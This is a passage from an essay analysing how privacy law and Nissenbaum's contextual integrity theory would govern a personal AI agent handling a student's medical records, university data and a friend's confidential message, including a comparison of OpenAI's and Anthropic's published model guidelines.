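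For example, a telemarketer that sold someone *Star Trek* memorabilia could use his details to process the order, but it would have to ask him again before selling those details to another company. Acquiring the data would bind that company even if it signed no contract. Schwartz's model includes damages for violations and institutions to police the market. He found partial precedents in existing statutes, such as the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which originally required a video shop to get a customer's permission each time it shared her rental history.

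Schwartz's model restricts only transfers to unaffiliated companies, so it has the same gap for affiliates as the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, although its limits on use might stop an affiliate from exploiting the data.

Other scholars object to treating personal data as property at all. Litman (2000) argued in *Information Privacy/Information Property* that property rights would encourage the market in personal data, not restrain it. Privacy laws now give people some rights that companies cannot make them bargain away, such as the right to delete their data. Daniel Solove warns on the TeachPrivacy blog that people who could sell their data might lose these rights too. Schwartz replies that property is a bundle of separate rights, and that the law can forbid the sale of some of them.

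That answers the objection, but it also makes the word "property" less important, because a legislature could impose the same limits on every holder without deciding that anyone owns the data. Cofone (2020), in *Beyond Data Ownership*, recommends something close to this, with continuing restrictions on use and stronger rights for individuals to sue over privacy harm. *The EU General Data Protection Regulation*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, found the draft GDPR "remarkably similar" to Schwartz's model.

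### Unaware recipients, free speech and clashing terms

It seems unfair to punish someone like Dana's lecturer for breaking a restriction they could not have known about. Part 2's general ban and the duty of confidence avoid this problem because they depend on notice. In *Vestergaard v. Bestnet* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a former employee was not liable for misusing trade secrets because she did not know that her new business was using them.

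But if the duty depends on notice, a careless or dishonest sender can remove the duty by leaving the notice out. Schwartz suggests that personal data could carry a barcode-like tag that lets each recipient check which rules apply. This would work better for a database than for an email in which an agent has paraphrased three documents. The law could at least hold the person who omits the notice responsible for what happens next.

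In the US, constitutional protection for free speech is a more serious obstacle. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast a phone call about a labour dispute, even though he had reason to know that someone else had recorded it illegally. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A general rule that strangers must keep other people's secrets could face similar challenges.

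Contracts are safer because the recipient has agreed to the restriction. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a source from suing newspapers that had promised not to name him. This is probably the best reason to prefer Hartzog's scheme to Schwartz's, though Schwartz accepts that free speech would put some uses of data beyond his model. Unlike the labour dispute in *Bartnicki*, Sam's depression is not a matter of public concern, so a narrow rule against passing on such messages would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a general one.

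Tracking is also a burden, because after ten transfers someone has to know who holds each copy and on what terms. Agents' logs make the record-keeping easier but create more copies of the secret. It would make sense to reserve the strictest duties for a few kinds of information, as Part 2 does.

The terms can also conflict. Dana's agent might write one paragraph from a letter it may use only for her insurance claim, grades it may share only with the university, and a message it may not share at all. Creative Commons licences have a similar problem, because people often cannot combine two works if each work's licence must also apply to the result. Applying the strictest term every time would be safe, but after enough transfers it might rule out every useful use of the information. A short list of standard terms, set by law, would reduce the conflicts but lose some of the flexibility that makes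 contracts attractive.

### Could Sam stop the insurer?

The table applies each device to flow 8, on the assumption that Dana's agent has wrongly included Sam's message in her claim.

| Device | Does the insurer owe a duty over Sam's message? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2 | No, because it did not come from an addiction clinic | Nobody |
| FERPA | No, because it did not come from a school or university | Nobody |
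| Gramm-Leach-Bliley reuse limits | No, because it came from Dana, not another financial institution | Nobody |
| Duty of confidence, if they lived in England | **Probably, once the insurer has notice** | Sam |
| Chain-link confidentiality | Only if the insurer accepted the terms | The party it promised, and Sam if the contract allows |
| Schwartz's property limits | Perhaps, if the limits began when Sam wrote to Dana | Sam |

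The American rules would not protect Sam even if he had told Dana about treatment for alcoholism. Part 2 covers information that a clinic creates, receives or acquires, so it would protect the clinic's record of his treatment but not his own account of it to a friend. If the agent sent his message to the disability office by mistake, the message would probably become part of Dana's education record under FERPA, and the university would then need Dana's consent, not Sam's, to disclose it.

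The first disclosure is hard to protect by contract, because friends don't sign confidentiality agreements before they talk. A messaging company could start the chain instead by requiring every company that connects an agent to its service to promise to protect everyone in a conversation, and by letting those people enforce the promise. That would help Sam against the agent's company and the model developer, but it would not bind the insurer, because opening an email does not amount to accepting a contract.

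Schwartz wrote about companies that trade in data, so it isn't clear when his limits would start to apply to a private message. Even if they applied immediately, the insurer would need some way to find out about them.

The duty of confidence suits Sam best. It requires no contract or regulated source, and he could bring the claim himself. But he has to show that the message was confidential, which would be difficult if he talks openly about his depression. He also has to learn that the insurer has the message, and an injunction would help little once the insurer has passed it on.

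The agent would protect Sam better by leaving the message out, and it should do so without comment. Part 2 lets a clinic tell a caller that federal rules restrict the disclosure of patient records, but not that they restrict a particular person's records, because that would reveal that the person is a patient. An agent that told the insurer it had withheld "confidential health information about Sam" would make the same mistake.

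## What does contextual integrity attach the obligation to?

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity attaches the obligation to the information flow, meaning one transfer of a certain kind of information about someone, from a sender to a recipient, on certain terms. If any of these details changes, the obligation may change too. A lawyer applying HIPAA starts with who holds Dana's letter, and a lawyer applying the GDPR starts with whether it is about an identifiable person. Under contextual integrity, neither fact settles what anyone may do with the letter.

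### Contexts and their norms

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, whereas many people equate it with secrecy or with control over their own data. A tenant who shows her landlord her payslips loses no privacy, because landlords ordinarily need to know whether tenants can pay. If privacy meant secrecy, people would have to give some up whenever they saw a doctor or rented a flat.

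What is appropriate depends on the social context, such as health care, education, finance or friendship. When a nurse tells a colleague about her divorce in the hospital canteen, the norms of friendship apply rather than those of medicine, because she is speaking as a friend even though she is in a hospital. Each context has typical roles and activities, but Nissenbaum thinks its purposes and values define it. Health care, for example, exists to cure disease and relieve pain, though people disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure. Nissenbaum admits that her earlier work did not stress purposes and values enough.

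Contexts also have informational norms, which resemble rules but may be unwritten. People don't ask colleagues what they earn, and they feel betrayed if a friend tells others about their troubled marriage. A complete norm has five parameters: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. When Dana's neurologist refers her to an epilepsy clinic, Dana is the subject, the neurologist is the sender, and the clinic is the recipient. The information is her scan, and the transmission principle is medical confidentiality.

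Consent is the most familiar transmission principle, but there are many others. Police can obtain information with a warrant, friends can swap secrets, and a company can buy a mailing list. Who must give consent also varies. For example, a school may need it from a parent instead of the pupil.

### Why the data or the holder alone is not enough

A law that prohibited all disclosure of epilepsy diagnoses would stop Dana's agent from sending the neurologist's letter to the disability office, which needs it. If the law instead allowed everyone at the university to see the diagnosis, the lecturer could read the letter too, although he only needs a new exam date.

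People seem to notice such differences. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a study in which Chanenson and Chetty interviewed nineteen high school students. The students were generally comfortable with their parents seeing their school data, but much more worried about other students seeing it. Nissenbaum cites two larger surveys in which people's judgements depended on all five parameters. When a description left one out, people could interpret the description in different ways.

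Street cameras change the transmission principle because the flow of information is no longer reciprocal. A pedestrian can look back at another pedestrian but cannot see whoever is watching through a camera. This change is easy to miss, and defenders of street cameras often argue that anyone walking past can see the people being filmed.

Detailed privacy laws do account for these differences. Nissenbaum reports that a close analysis of HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act found all five parameters in their rules.

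A hospital's records system serves a single setting, so it can usually assume that the subject is a patient and consider only a limited set of staff roles. Dana's agent can do neither, because in one afternoon it handles information about a patient, a student, a policyholder and a friend.

### Writing the norms as logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of the theory into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at different times. Nissenbaum was one of the four authors. They distinguished positive norms, which permit a message, from negative norms, which restrict it. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, give the central condition essentially as follows:

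□ ∀p₁, p₂, m. send(p₁, p₂, m) → [(φ⁺₁ ∨ φ⁺₂ ∨ …) ∧ (φ⁻₁ ∧ φ⁻₂ ∧ …)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every moment, always |
| ∀p₁, p₂, m | For every sender p₁, recipient p₂ and message m |
| send(p₁, p₂, m) | p₁ sends m to p₂ |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| φ⁺₁, φ⁺₂ … | The permitting norms |
| φ⁻₁, φ⁻₂ … | The restricting norms |
| ∨ | Or |
| ∧ | And |

In words, whenever anyone sends a message, at least one permitting norm must allow it and it must satisfy every restricting norm.

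Each norm combines a description of the people's roles and the information in a flow, θ, with a condition about time, ψ. For example, ψ might be that the subject has already consented or that the sender will notify her later. A permitting norm has the form θ ∧ ψ, so it allows a message only if both parts are true. A restricting norm has the form θ → ψ, so a message that does not fit θ satisfies it automatically.

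One HIPAA provision lets a covered entity disclose protected health information for its own treatment, payment or health care operations. DeYoung and colleagues encode it as a permitting norm, with t for the type of information and u for the purpose:

φ⁺ = activerole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ (t ∈ PHI) ∧ [u ∈ treatment(p₁) ∨ u ∈ payment(p₁) ∨ u ∈ operations(p₁)]

Here ∈ means "is a kind of", PHI is protected health information, and "activerole" means the sender is currently acting in that role. A neurologist who treats Dana at the hospital and sends her scan to an epilepsy clinic meets all three conditions.

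HIPAA also generally requires a patient's authorisation before a hospital discloses psychotherapy notes. Leaving out the exceptions, and writing q for the patient and ◆ for "at some earlier time", the restricting norm is:

φ⁻ = [activerole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ (t ∈ psychotherapy-notes)] → ◆ authorise(q, p₁, t)

The scan satisfies this norm because it is not a psychotherapy note. If the neurologist attached notes from Dana's therapist, the message would still satisfy the permitting norm but would violate the restricting norm unless Dana had already authorised the disclosure.

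The 2006 logic could not express purposes, so DeYoung and colleagues added them. They also needed a new construct for the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's reuse rule, which lets a company pass on a bank's customer data only if the bank could have done so. To decide whether the current holder may send the data, the software must check whether the bank may send it, so the definition of "may send" refers to itself. This is one precise form of a duty that follows data, because whether each later holder may send the data depends on whether an earlier holder could.

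Some legal duties don't fit such formulas. DeYoung and colleagues left out a requirement that government agencies set "appropriate standards" for the security of financial records, because it doesn't specify a particular action. The *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) notes that clauses in these laws can also depend on people's beliefs. A computer can check whether Dana signed a form before the hospital sent her notes more easily than what a doctor believed.

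### Verdicts on Dana's eight flows

*Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's online glossary of contextual integrity, sets out a procedure for applying the theory. An analyst identifies the social context, describes the information flow using the five parameters, and compares it with the context's norms. The flow may conform to the norms, breach one of them, or fall into a gap that no norm covers. A breach or a gap calls for further evaluation.

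The table applies this procedure to Dana's exam extension. An agent has no settled social role, so the table lists the company behind it as Dana's assistant and Dana as the sender of the outgoing messages. The verdicts are judgements about ordinary expectations at a university, and people in another society might reasonably judge differently.

| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information | Transmission principle | Verdict |
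|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana, as patient | Hospital | Agent's company | Diagnosis and medication | At Dana's request, in confidence | Conforms |
| 2 | Dana, as student | University | Agent's company | Enrolment, exam dates, grades | At Dana's request, in confidence | Conforms |
| 3 | Dana and Sam, as friends | Dana, from her chat | Agent's company | Seizure, Sam's depression | Confidence between friends | Gap for Sam's message |
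| 4 | Dana and Sam | Agent's company | Model developer | Text from flows 1 to 3 | In confidence, only to complete the task | Gap |
| 5 | Dana, perhaps Sam | Agent's company | Its memory store | Details for later tasks | Dana's general permission | Gap for Dana, breach for Sam |
| 6 | Dana, as student | Dana, through her agent | Disability office | Diagnosis and its effect on exams | In confidence, to arrange support | Conforms |
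| 7 | Dana, as student | Dana, through her agent | Lecturer | Request for a new date | To reschedule the exam | Conforms without the diagnosis |
| 8 | Dana, as policyholder | Dana, through her agent | Travel insurer | Evidence that she could not travel | In confidence, to decide the claim | Conforms without Sam's message |

*The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), a paper on software that prevents data leaks, describes a professor who breaches a norm by giving a teaching assistant a student's confidential medical record. Sending the diagnosis in flow 7 would resemble this example.

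Flow 2 conforms even though moving an exam doesn't require Dana's grades, since a human assistant with access to her university account might see them too. Noah Apthorpe, a computer scientist, told the 2026 symposium that contextual integrity and data minimisation, the principle of collecting only what a purpose requires, can each reveal problems that the other does not. Here, Dana's agent should skip the grades because they are unnecessary, even if no social norm forbids an assistant to look.

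The logic and the glossary treat gaps differently. Under the formula, no one may send a message unless a norm permits it, so the agent would have to stop at flow 4. Under the glossary's procedure, a gap is a reason to evaluate the practice. Stopping is the safer default for software, but if developers applied it strictly, their agents could do little that people had not already agreed to allow.

### When a duty continues and when it changes

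A norm's transmission principle can affect what happens after a transfer. If Sam tells Dana about his depression in confidence, that confidentiality limits what she may do with the information next. Her agent's company acts for her, and the model developer acts for the company, so both should keep the same confidence. The requirement of confidentiality still applies in flows 3, 4 and 5, and is why the message should not reach the insurer in flow 8.

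Medical confidentiality exists to protect Dana, so it does not stop her from sharing the neurologist's letter. The disability office should keep the letter confidential too, but for a different reason. Students would stop asking for help if the office told their lecturers everything. The office's duty also allows different uses of the letter. The office can use it to arrange extra time in an exam, which is not the hospital's job, but unlike the hospital, it has no reason to discuss Dana's medication with an epilepsy clinic.

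Sometimes a new context rightly brings norms that the subject would not choose. California requires doctors to report patients with disorders that cause lapses of consciousness, and the report can lead the state to restrict their driving licences. If Dana lived there, her neurologist would have to disclose her epilepsy whether or not she agreed. The licensing authority could then use the diagnosis to protect other road users rather than to treat her, but it would still have no reason to tell her employer.

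Under contextual integrity, someone has to decide at each transfer whether the earlier condition still applies and what norms the recipient's context legitimately adds. A duty doesn't automatically stay attached to data, but a new holder can't simply replace it with rules of its own. An agent should honor the original confidence until it has a good reason to treat the new context differently.

A change of ownership is not such a reason. Nissenbaum worries that a company can obtain data by taking over another company, even where strict rules would have limited or prohibited a transfer between them. Anupam Datta, who co-developed the 2006 logic, has urged her to add a sixth parameter for the use of information, and she wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. An agent's memory is another reason to add it, because when the company uses Dana's old medical details in a new task, the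 information may not pass to anyone new, and a theory that covers only transfers could miss the problem.

### How the theory judges new practices

Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, because she thinks they usually represent a compromise among many interests. A new practice that breaks those norms may still be better, and without allowing for this, contextual integrity would rule out almost every innovation. To decide whether the new practice is better, the analyst considers the interests of everyone affected, wider ethical and political values such as freedom and fairness, and the purposes of the context.

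Nissenbaum first described this as a comparison between a new practice and the one it disrupts. She has since concluded that many new practices have no clear predecessor and that an analyst can evaluate them directly. That helps with agents, because Dana probably never had a human secretary who read all her private chats.

When an agent reads Sam's message and saves it for later, Dana gains a little convenience and the company may gain material for improving its product, while Sam takes on a risk and gets nothing. It also seems unfair for a company to gain power over someone who never became its customer. The effect on friendship may matter even more. If a company also stores what Sam tells Dana, he may stop confiding in her when he is unwell.

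The agent could still open the chat in some cases. Nissenbaum prefers to adjust a flow rather than ban it where possible, for example by limiting who receives the information or under what conditions. The agent could look for the date of Dana's seizure, ignore what Sam wrote about himself, and save only the date. The model developer could process the text to produce an answer and then delete it.

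The context's purposes can also favor sharing information that the person it describes wants kept private. A patient with an infectious disease might prefer that nobody knew, but sharing the diagnosis with public health officials can protect other people. This is a major difference from consent-based theories, under which the patient's objection would normally be decisive.

### When a harmless detail reveals a sensitive one

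An agent can disclose a diagnosis without naming it. Suppose Dana's agent tells her lecturer that the exam room must not have flickering lights. Many people would guess that she has epilepsy.

Nissenbaum describes such inferences as moving up a "data food chain", from lower-order information to something more revealing. Her best-known example is the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Customers knew that Target recorded what they bought, but many people were shocked that it could use those records to detect a pregnancy.

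Nissenbaum argues that being able to infer something does not make it appropriate to know or use it. Companies often assume instead that if they may lawfully hold data, they may also use whatever they can infer from it. If people normally tell a shop about a pregnancy only when they choose to, that norm still applies when the shop infers the pregnancy from purchases of vitamins and toiletries.

She doesn't claim that the strictest norm always applies to the ingredients either. An analyst should evaluate the flow of the inferred fact separately, and this may sometimes justify tighter limits on the original information. The US government proposed a similar limit in 2011 for ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used in bombs. The proposal required buyers of more than a set amount to register.

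By the same reasoning, Dana's agent should usually send the request about the lights to the disability office, which can book a suitable room without explaining why. If the lecturer is setting up the room himself, the agent may have to tell him about the lights, but still not about the seizure.

In a survey of 598 people by Shore Ingber and Andalibi, described in the 2026 symposium report, respondents were more comfortable with flows of AI-generated information about the present or near future than about the distant future. An agent's forecast that Dana will have more seizures in ten years may therefore need stricter treatment than a record of last week's seizures.

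An agent cannot withhold every detail that might reveal something. Someone who knows a clinic's opening hours could guess from Dana's absence on Tuesdays that she has an appointment there. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), which defends the theory in response to AI inference, keeps the five parameters. They remain useful even when facts are easy to infer, because it still matters whether Dana's neurologist or her insurer draws the conclusion.

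Nissenbaum concedes that the theory has more trouble with what she calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks, sensor readings and map coordinates. They have little social meaning until someone interprets them, so no norm obviously applies. Temperature, light and motion readings can show where people are and when, yet a manufacturer of smart building controls once told researchers that privacy was irrelevant to its products because they recorded only those readings.

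An agent company's logs have the same problem. A series of login times reveals little until someone notices that Dana opens the hospital portal at three in the morning. Nissenbaum argues that companies should disclose how they derive revealing facts and have to show that the results cause no harm, because the companies that profit from inferences know best which ones are possible. She and several colleagues have also worked on adding the "origin" of information to the theory, for cases where the type of information is no longer a reliable guide.

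### A general standard with rules for each sector

Nissenbaum and colleagues criticize general privacy laws, arguing that one detailed rule for all personal data will be wrong in some settings. They add that laws affecting every industry draw lobbying from all of them, which can leave only weak provisions that every industry will accept.

But American sector laws leave gaps, as the example of Dana's consumer agent shows. One solution is a general law that sets minimum protections, with stricter rules for particular sectors. Nissenbaum and colleagues object that some contexts need information to flow more freely than the minimum protections would allow. Lawmakers would then be tempted to allow those flows through consent, despite its familiar problems. Another option is to let industries develop their own best practices for an agency to approve, though an industry might capture an agency that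 lacks expertise.

Nissenbaum and colleagues prefer a general legal standard based on contextual integrity, and specific rules for common situations in each sector. Where no specific rule existed, courts would apply the general standard, much as they decide negligence cases. Courts could consider surveys, professional codes, industry practice and informal norms. Like the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the sector rules would apply to activities rather than to kinds of company.

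In Dana's case, education regulators might specify which details a disability office can share with a lecturer. Health regulators could write rules for anyone who handles medical records, including her agent's company. The general standard would cover the rest, such as Sam's chat. This combination suits agents better than choosing between one universal rule and a list of regulated industries, because a company whose product works across many sectors would always have some duty.

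This approach creates uncertainty, and Nissenbaum and colleagues accept that companies can struggle to comply with broad standards. An agent has to decide in seconds whether a disclosure is appropriate, a question that may take a court two years. Specific rules would therefore have to cover most routine flows, and developers would need to build in a cautious default for the rest.

### Unjust norms and uncertain judges

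Established norms can be bad. A university might traditionally make disabled students explain their diagnoses to every lecturer. A student who objected would be challenging the norm itself rather than complaining that someone had broken it.

Nissenbaum acknowledges that critics may call her trust in established practice naive, since powerful people often decide what becomes established. She replies that the evaluation can expose a bad norm. At this university, lecturers could assess students fairly without knowing their diagnoses, and the tradition probably discourages some students from seeking help. The tradition would fail the evaluation on students' interests, fairness and the purposes of education.

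This is a good answer in principle, but people who use the theory often skip that step. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) observe that studies of technology and its users mostly use the theory to measure which flows people find appropriate and rarely evaluate those flows. A developer who trained an agent only on such measurements would teach it existing conventions, including unfair ones.

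Resignation can also look like approval in these measurements. The students in Chanenson and Chetty's study often trusted whatever software their school had chosen, but they had little choice about using it. Apthorpe warns of "context gaming", in which companies shape people's expectations with misleading designs and then cite those expectations as evidence that a practice is acceptable. If enough people click past a screen that lets an agent remember everything, the agent's company might claim that a new norm exists.

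Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, predicts that this would happen in court if the theory became law. He imagines neutral judges hearing cases between individuals and well-funded technology companies. A company that lost could alter the practice slightly and try again. If it won, people might get used to the practice, which would then become part of the background for judging later cases, and the law would protect less and less over time.

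He also thinks the evaluation is too open-ended to constrain judges. Nissenbaum lists many values, including freedom, democracy and efficiency, without ranking them, so he suggests the theory may have no clear-cut violations. But some cases are clear. For example, if Dana's agent tells an insurer about Sam's depression and the insurer has no use for the information, every part of the evaluation counts against the disclosure. His criticism is stronger in cases such as agent memory, where convenience is a real benefit and reasonable judges could disagree.

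Diamantis predicts what courts would do without offering evidence from places that have adopted the theory, and he concedes that every other theory of privacy might be worse. But his argument is a good reason not to rely on a general standard alone. A specific rule, such as a ban on using third parties' private messages for training, would be harder for a company to weaken case by case.

### Which context does a general agent belong to?

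The theory depends on identifying the right context, which the parties to a dispute may disagree about. Diamantis uses Google as an example. Nissenbaum has compared people using a search engine to readers in a library, which suggests strong protection for their searches. Google might call them customers, and advertisers might call them an audience. An agent's company could similarly claim that Dana is buying a personalised service in which constant data collection is normal, while Dana thinks she has hired a discreet secretary.

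The Obama White House included respect for context in its 2012 proposal for a privacy bill of rights. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum argued that "context" should mean a social domain such as health or education, not a technology or a company's business model. Otherwise, a company could change its obligations just by changing its product. She had similarly argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that bank customers can reasonably expect the same rules whether they use a website, a telephone or a branch.

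This answers much of the objection. The analysis applies to one flow at a time, so an agent that works in many contexts doesn't need a single context for all its work. An email about an insurance claim belongs to the insurance context whether Dana or her software writes it, and a request for exam support belongs to the education context. Using an agent to send these messages doesn't change why people send them.

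The answer is less complete for what happens inside the agent. In flows 4 and 5, the model developer and the memory store receive medical, educational and personal information together, and no established social domain covers an assistant that handles all three. Nissenbaum and other panellists at the 2026 symposium discussed how agents blur who is sending, who is receiving and who is accountable. They also worried that the word "agent" can conceal whose interests the software serves, since it suggests a loyal representative even when a company has commercial reasons to collect more data.

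A human secretary is a useful but limited comparison. Dana could expect a secretary to carry a letter from the hospital to the disability office without treating it as his own, but she would not expect him to copy it for an employer that was developing a product. On this view, the agent's company and the model developer should keep the conditions attached to each piece of information while they process it, and not claim a new context merely because the pieces are now in one place. The comparison is weakest for memory, because a secretary cannot help remembering some of what he reads, while a company chooses what its software keeps.

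## Whose norms should an agent follow when they conflict?

Suppose Dana tells her agent to forward Sam's message about his depression to Priya, a mutual friend who is worried about him. Dana's instruction is clear, and no American health privacy law stops her from forwarding it. But the company behind the agent may have a policy against sending other people's health information without checking first. And Sam wrote only to Dana, probably expecting her to keep it to herself.

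An agent can take its norms from the user's instructions, the deployer's policy, the law that governs the source or recipient, or the expectations under which someone first shared the information.

### The case for each source

Dana usually knows more about her own life than any company or legislator, which is a good reason to follow her instructions. She may know that Priya looked after Sam through an earlier bad spell, a fact that isn't in any file the agent can read. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan et al., 2025) also describes theories that define privacy as control over one's own information. On these theories, privacy protects autonomy because it lets people choose how to present themselves and which relationships to form. The theories support Dana's choices about her own epilepsy much better than her choices about Sam's depression.

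Deployers have a reasonable claim too. A university that supplies an agent to its disability office knows which staff may see a diagnosis, and it can write one rule in advance instead of leaving every decision to a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's published account of how its Claude models should behave, asks Claude to respect a business customer's right to make "reasonable product decisions without requiring justification". But deployers also have their own interests. Under OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, for example, if a user connects her contacts, the company can identify which of them use its services and tell her when others join. Dana might find this useful, but Sam has no say in whether she uploads her address book.

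Legislatures make law in public, courts interpret it, and voters can eventually change it, but Dana can't vote on a company's policy. Law's weakness as a guide is that it leaves many disclosures unregulated, including most of what friends tell each other.

Sam has a say only if the agent follows the original expectations. Nissenbaum's presumption in favour of established norms protects people like him, who aren't present when someone decides to share information. But an agent may have to infer these norms from a few lines of chat. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply contextual integrity to language models, warns that applying the theory is "far from trivial".

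### Loyalty to the user

The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that digital companies should be "information fiduciaries", with obligations to their users like those of doctors to patients and lawyers to clients. *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu, 2021) lists the three duties this would create: care, confidentiality and loyalty.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that a company owes a person a duty of loyalty when it invites her trust and controls her data and what she sees online, and when she makes herself vulnerable by relying on it. Under this duty, the company must not design its products or process her data in ways that conflict with her best interests. Personal agents fit these conditions well. Dana lets hers into her hospital portal, and its conversational manner may encourage her to tell it more. Register and colleagues cite early evidence that people may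 share more personal details with such systems than with other people.

Loyalty can mean obedience or protection. A lawyer advises her client but ultimately follows the client's wishes, even when she thinks they are a mistake, whereas the trustee of a teenage orphan can refuse to spend the inheritance on sports cars. Richards and Hartzog prefer protection because consumers know so little about what technology companies do with their data. That seems right for a social media feed, which nobody instructs. But Dana gives her agent instructions all day, so it is more like the lawyer. It would make sense to require the company to protect Dana's best interests when it designs the product and decides how to use her data, while the agent follows her wishes within a task.

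Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit when it exploits its users. Other critics call the duty of loyalty to users vague and too focused on individuals. Hartzog and Richards (2021), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, reply that specific rules should supplement the general duty in five areas: collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation. For example, a ban on using medical letters to target advertisements would leave little doubt about whose interests came first.

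Loyalty to Dana does not by itself protect Sam. A perfectly loyal agent might mention his depression to the insurer if doing so made her claim more sympathetic. Hu's proposal would help by giving people a legal duty to take reasonable steps against the misuse of personal data they hold, if they know facts suggesting that whoever wants it is highly likely to misuse it. The duty is most useful where the wrongdoer acts deliberately or recklessly, serious harm is likely, and the holder can detect and prevent the misuse without undue burden. Dana would have to refuse if someone harassing Sam asked for his message, but not if Priya did. Hu writes about human gatekeepers, but an agent could apply the same test.

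### Agents that follow the law

In 2025, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argued for "law-following AI". They want agents to be loyal to the people they serve but to refuse illegal instructions, even from their owners. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would commit crimes for whoever controls them. A human employee may refuse to break the law out of conscience or fear of prison, but these may not restrain software. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties directly on agents without having to give them the rights of persons.

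O'Keefe and colleagues focus on high-stakes settings such as government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Their argument is persuasive for clear violations. If Dana told her agent to break into Sam's email account, the agent should refuse, however good her reasons sounded.

Following the law is less helpful for deciding about ordinary disclosures. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR applies to Dana while her use is purely personal, so an agent that avoided only illegal acts could send Sam's message to almost anyone she named.

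### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

AI companies' privacy rules for models have long covered what a model might repeat from its training. According to an archived Anthropic notice, the company trains Claude not to disclose personal data it picked up incidentally in training, with specific rules to protect people who aren't public figures. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, included a general commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". A rule about training data does little to protect Sam, because his message reaches the agent from Dana's account.

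The October 29, 2026 version is more useful to him. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the company reorganised the document around five values. One is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report, quotes the Spec's rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model must weigh the benefit of using context against risks such as outdated information or the wrong audience. The Spec also requires "contextual integrity". In its example, a woman who once told the model she was pregnant asks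 it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

OpenAI also ranks instructions. Its own root-level rules come first, then instructions from the developers who build products on its models, then those from users. A preference the model has only inferred never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's description of the root level's purpose now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws" and less on physical harm. He thinks this change is bad, but for Sam it looks like an improvement, at least on paper, because neither Dana nor the deployer can switch off a root-level rule.

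Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems open to that criticism, because hardly anyone would want the model to announce the news. The case would be harder if the woman asked for a note to her manager explaining why she needed every other Thursday morning off.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish Claude's "principals", whose instructions it should act on, from people whose interests it should only weigh, such as third parties. Dana is a principal and Sam is not. But Claude should generally put acting ethically above being helpful to its principals, so Dana's instruction would not automatically outweigh serious harm to Sam. In the version of the constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic included individual privacy among the values Claude should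 weigh and told Claude not to help a business customer act illegally against its own users, for example by collecting their data without authorisation.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

### Five conflicts

**Sam's message.** Before forwarding the message to Priya, the agent might suggest that Dana send a shorter one, such as "Sam could do with a call this week," which may be all Priya needs. If Dana still wants to send the original, the agent should send it. Dana knows both friends, she could forward it herself in a few seconds, and a refusal would let a software company decide what friends may tell each other.

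The answer changes if Dana writes that she wants Sam to lose his job and asks the agent to send the message to his employer. All three of Hu's conditions then apply: Dana is deliberately doing wrong, serious harm is likely, and the agent can easily prevent it. The agent should therefore refuse. Anthropic's terms, which appear in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, also forbid customers from misusing private information such as health data. Scale matters too, because Dana could ask in one sentence for a list of every friend who had ever mentioned a mental illness, which none of them would have expected when they confided in her.

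If the deployer wants to reuse Dana's letter for advertising or training, the agent usually has no chance to object, because the company can copy the letter from its own database. The norm therefore has to bind the company, which has a financial incentive to reuse data. The trade publication The Keyword reported that under a policy dated April 30, 2026, OpenAI shares limited identifiers, such as cookie IDs, with marketing partners in the US. Sharing these identifiers is very different from selling medical letters, which OpenAI has promised not to do.

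Using the letter for advertising would be disloyal, because the company would be exploiting Dana's illness for someone else's profit. Training on it is less clear, since she might be glad to help improve how agents handle medical documents. The company should ask her separately and treat silence as a no. But Dana cannot consent for Sam, so his message should stay out of the training data whatever she answers.

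A deployer might instruct a model to recommend a sponsor's products to users with epilepsy. The model can respect most product decisions and still refuse this one, because Dana believes it is choosing for her benefit.

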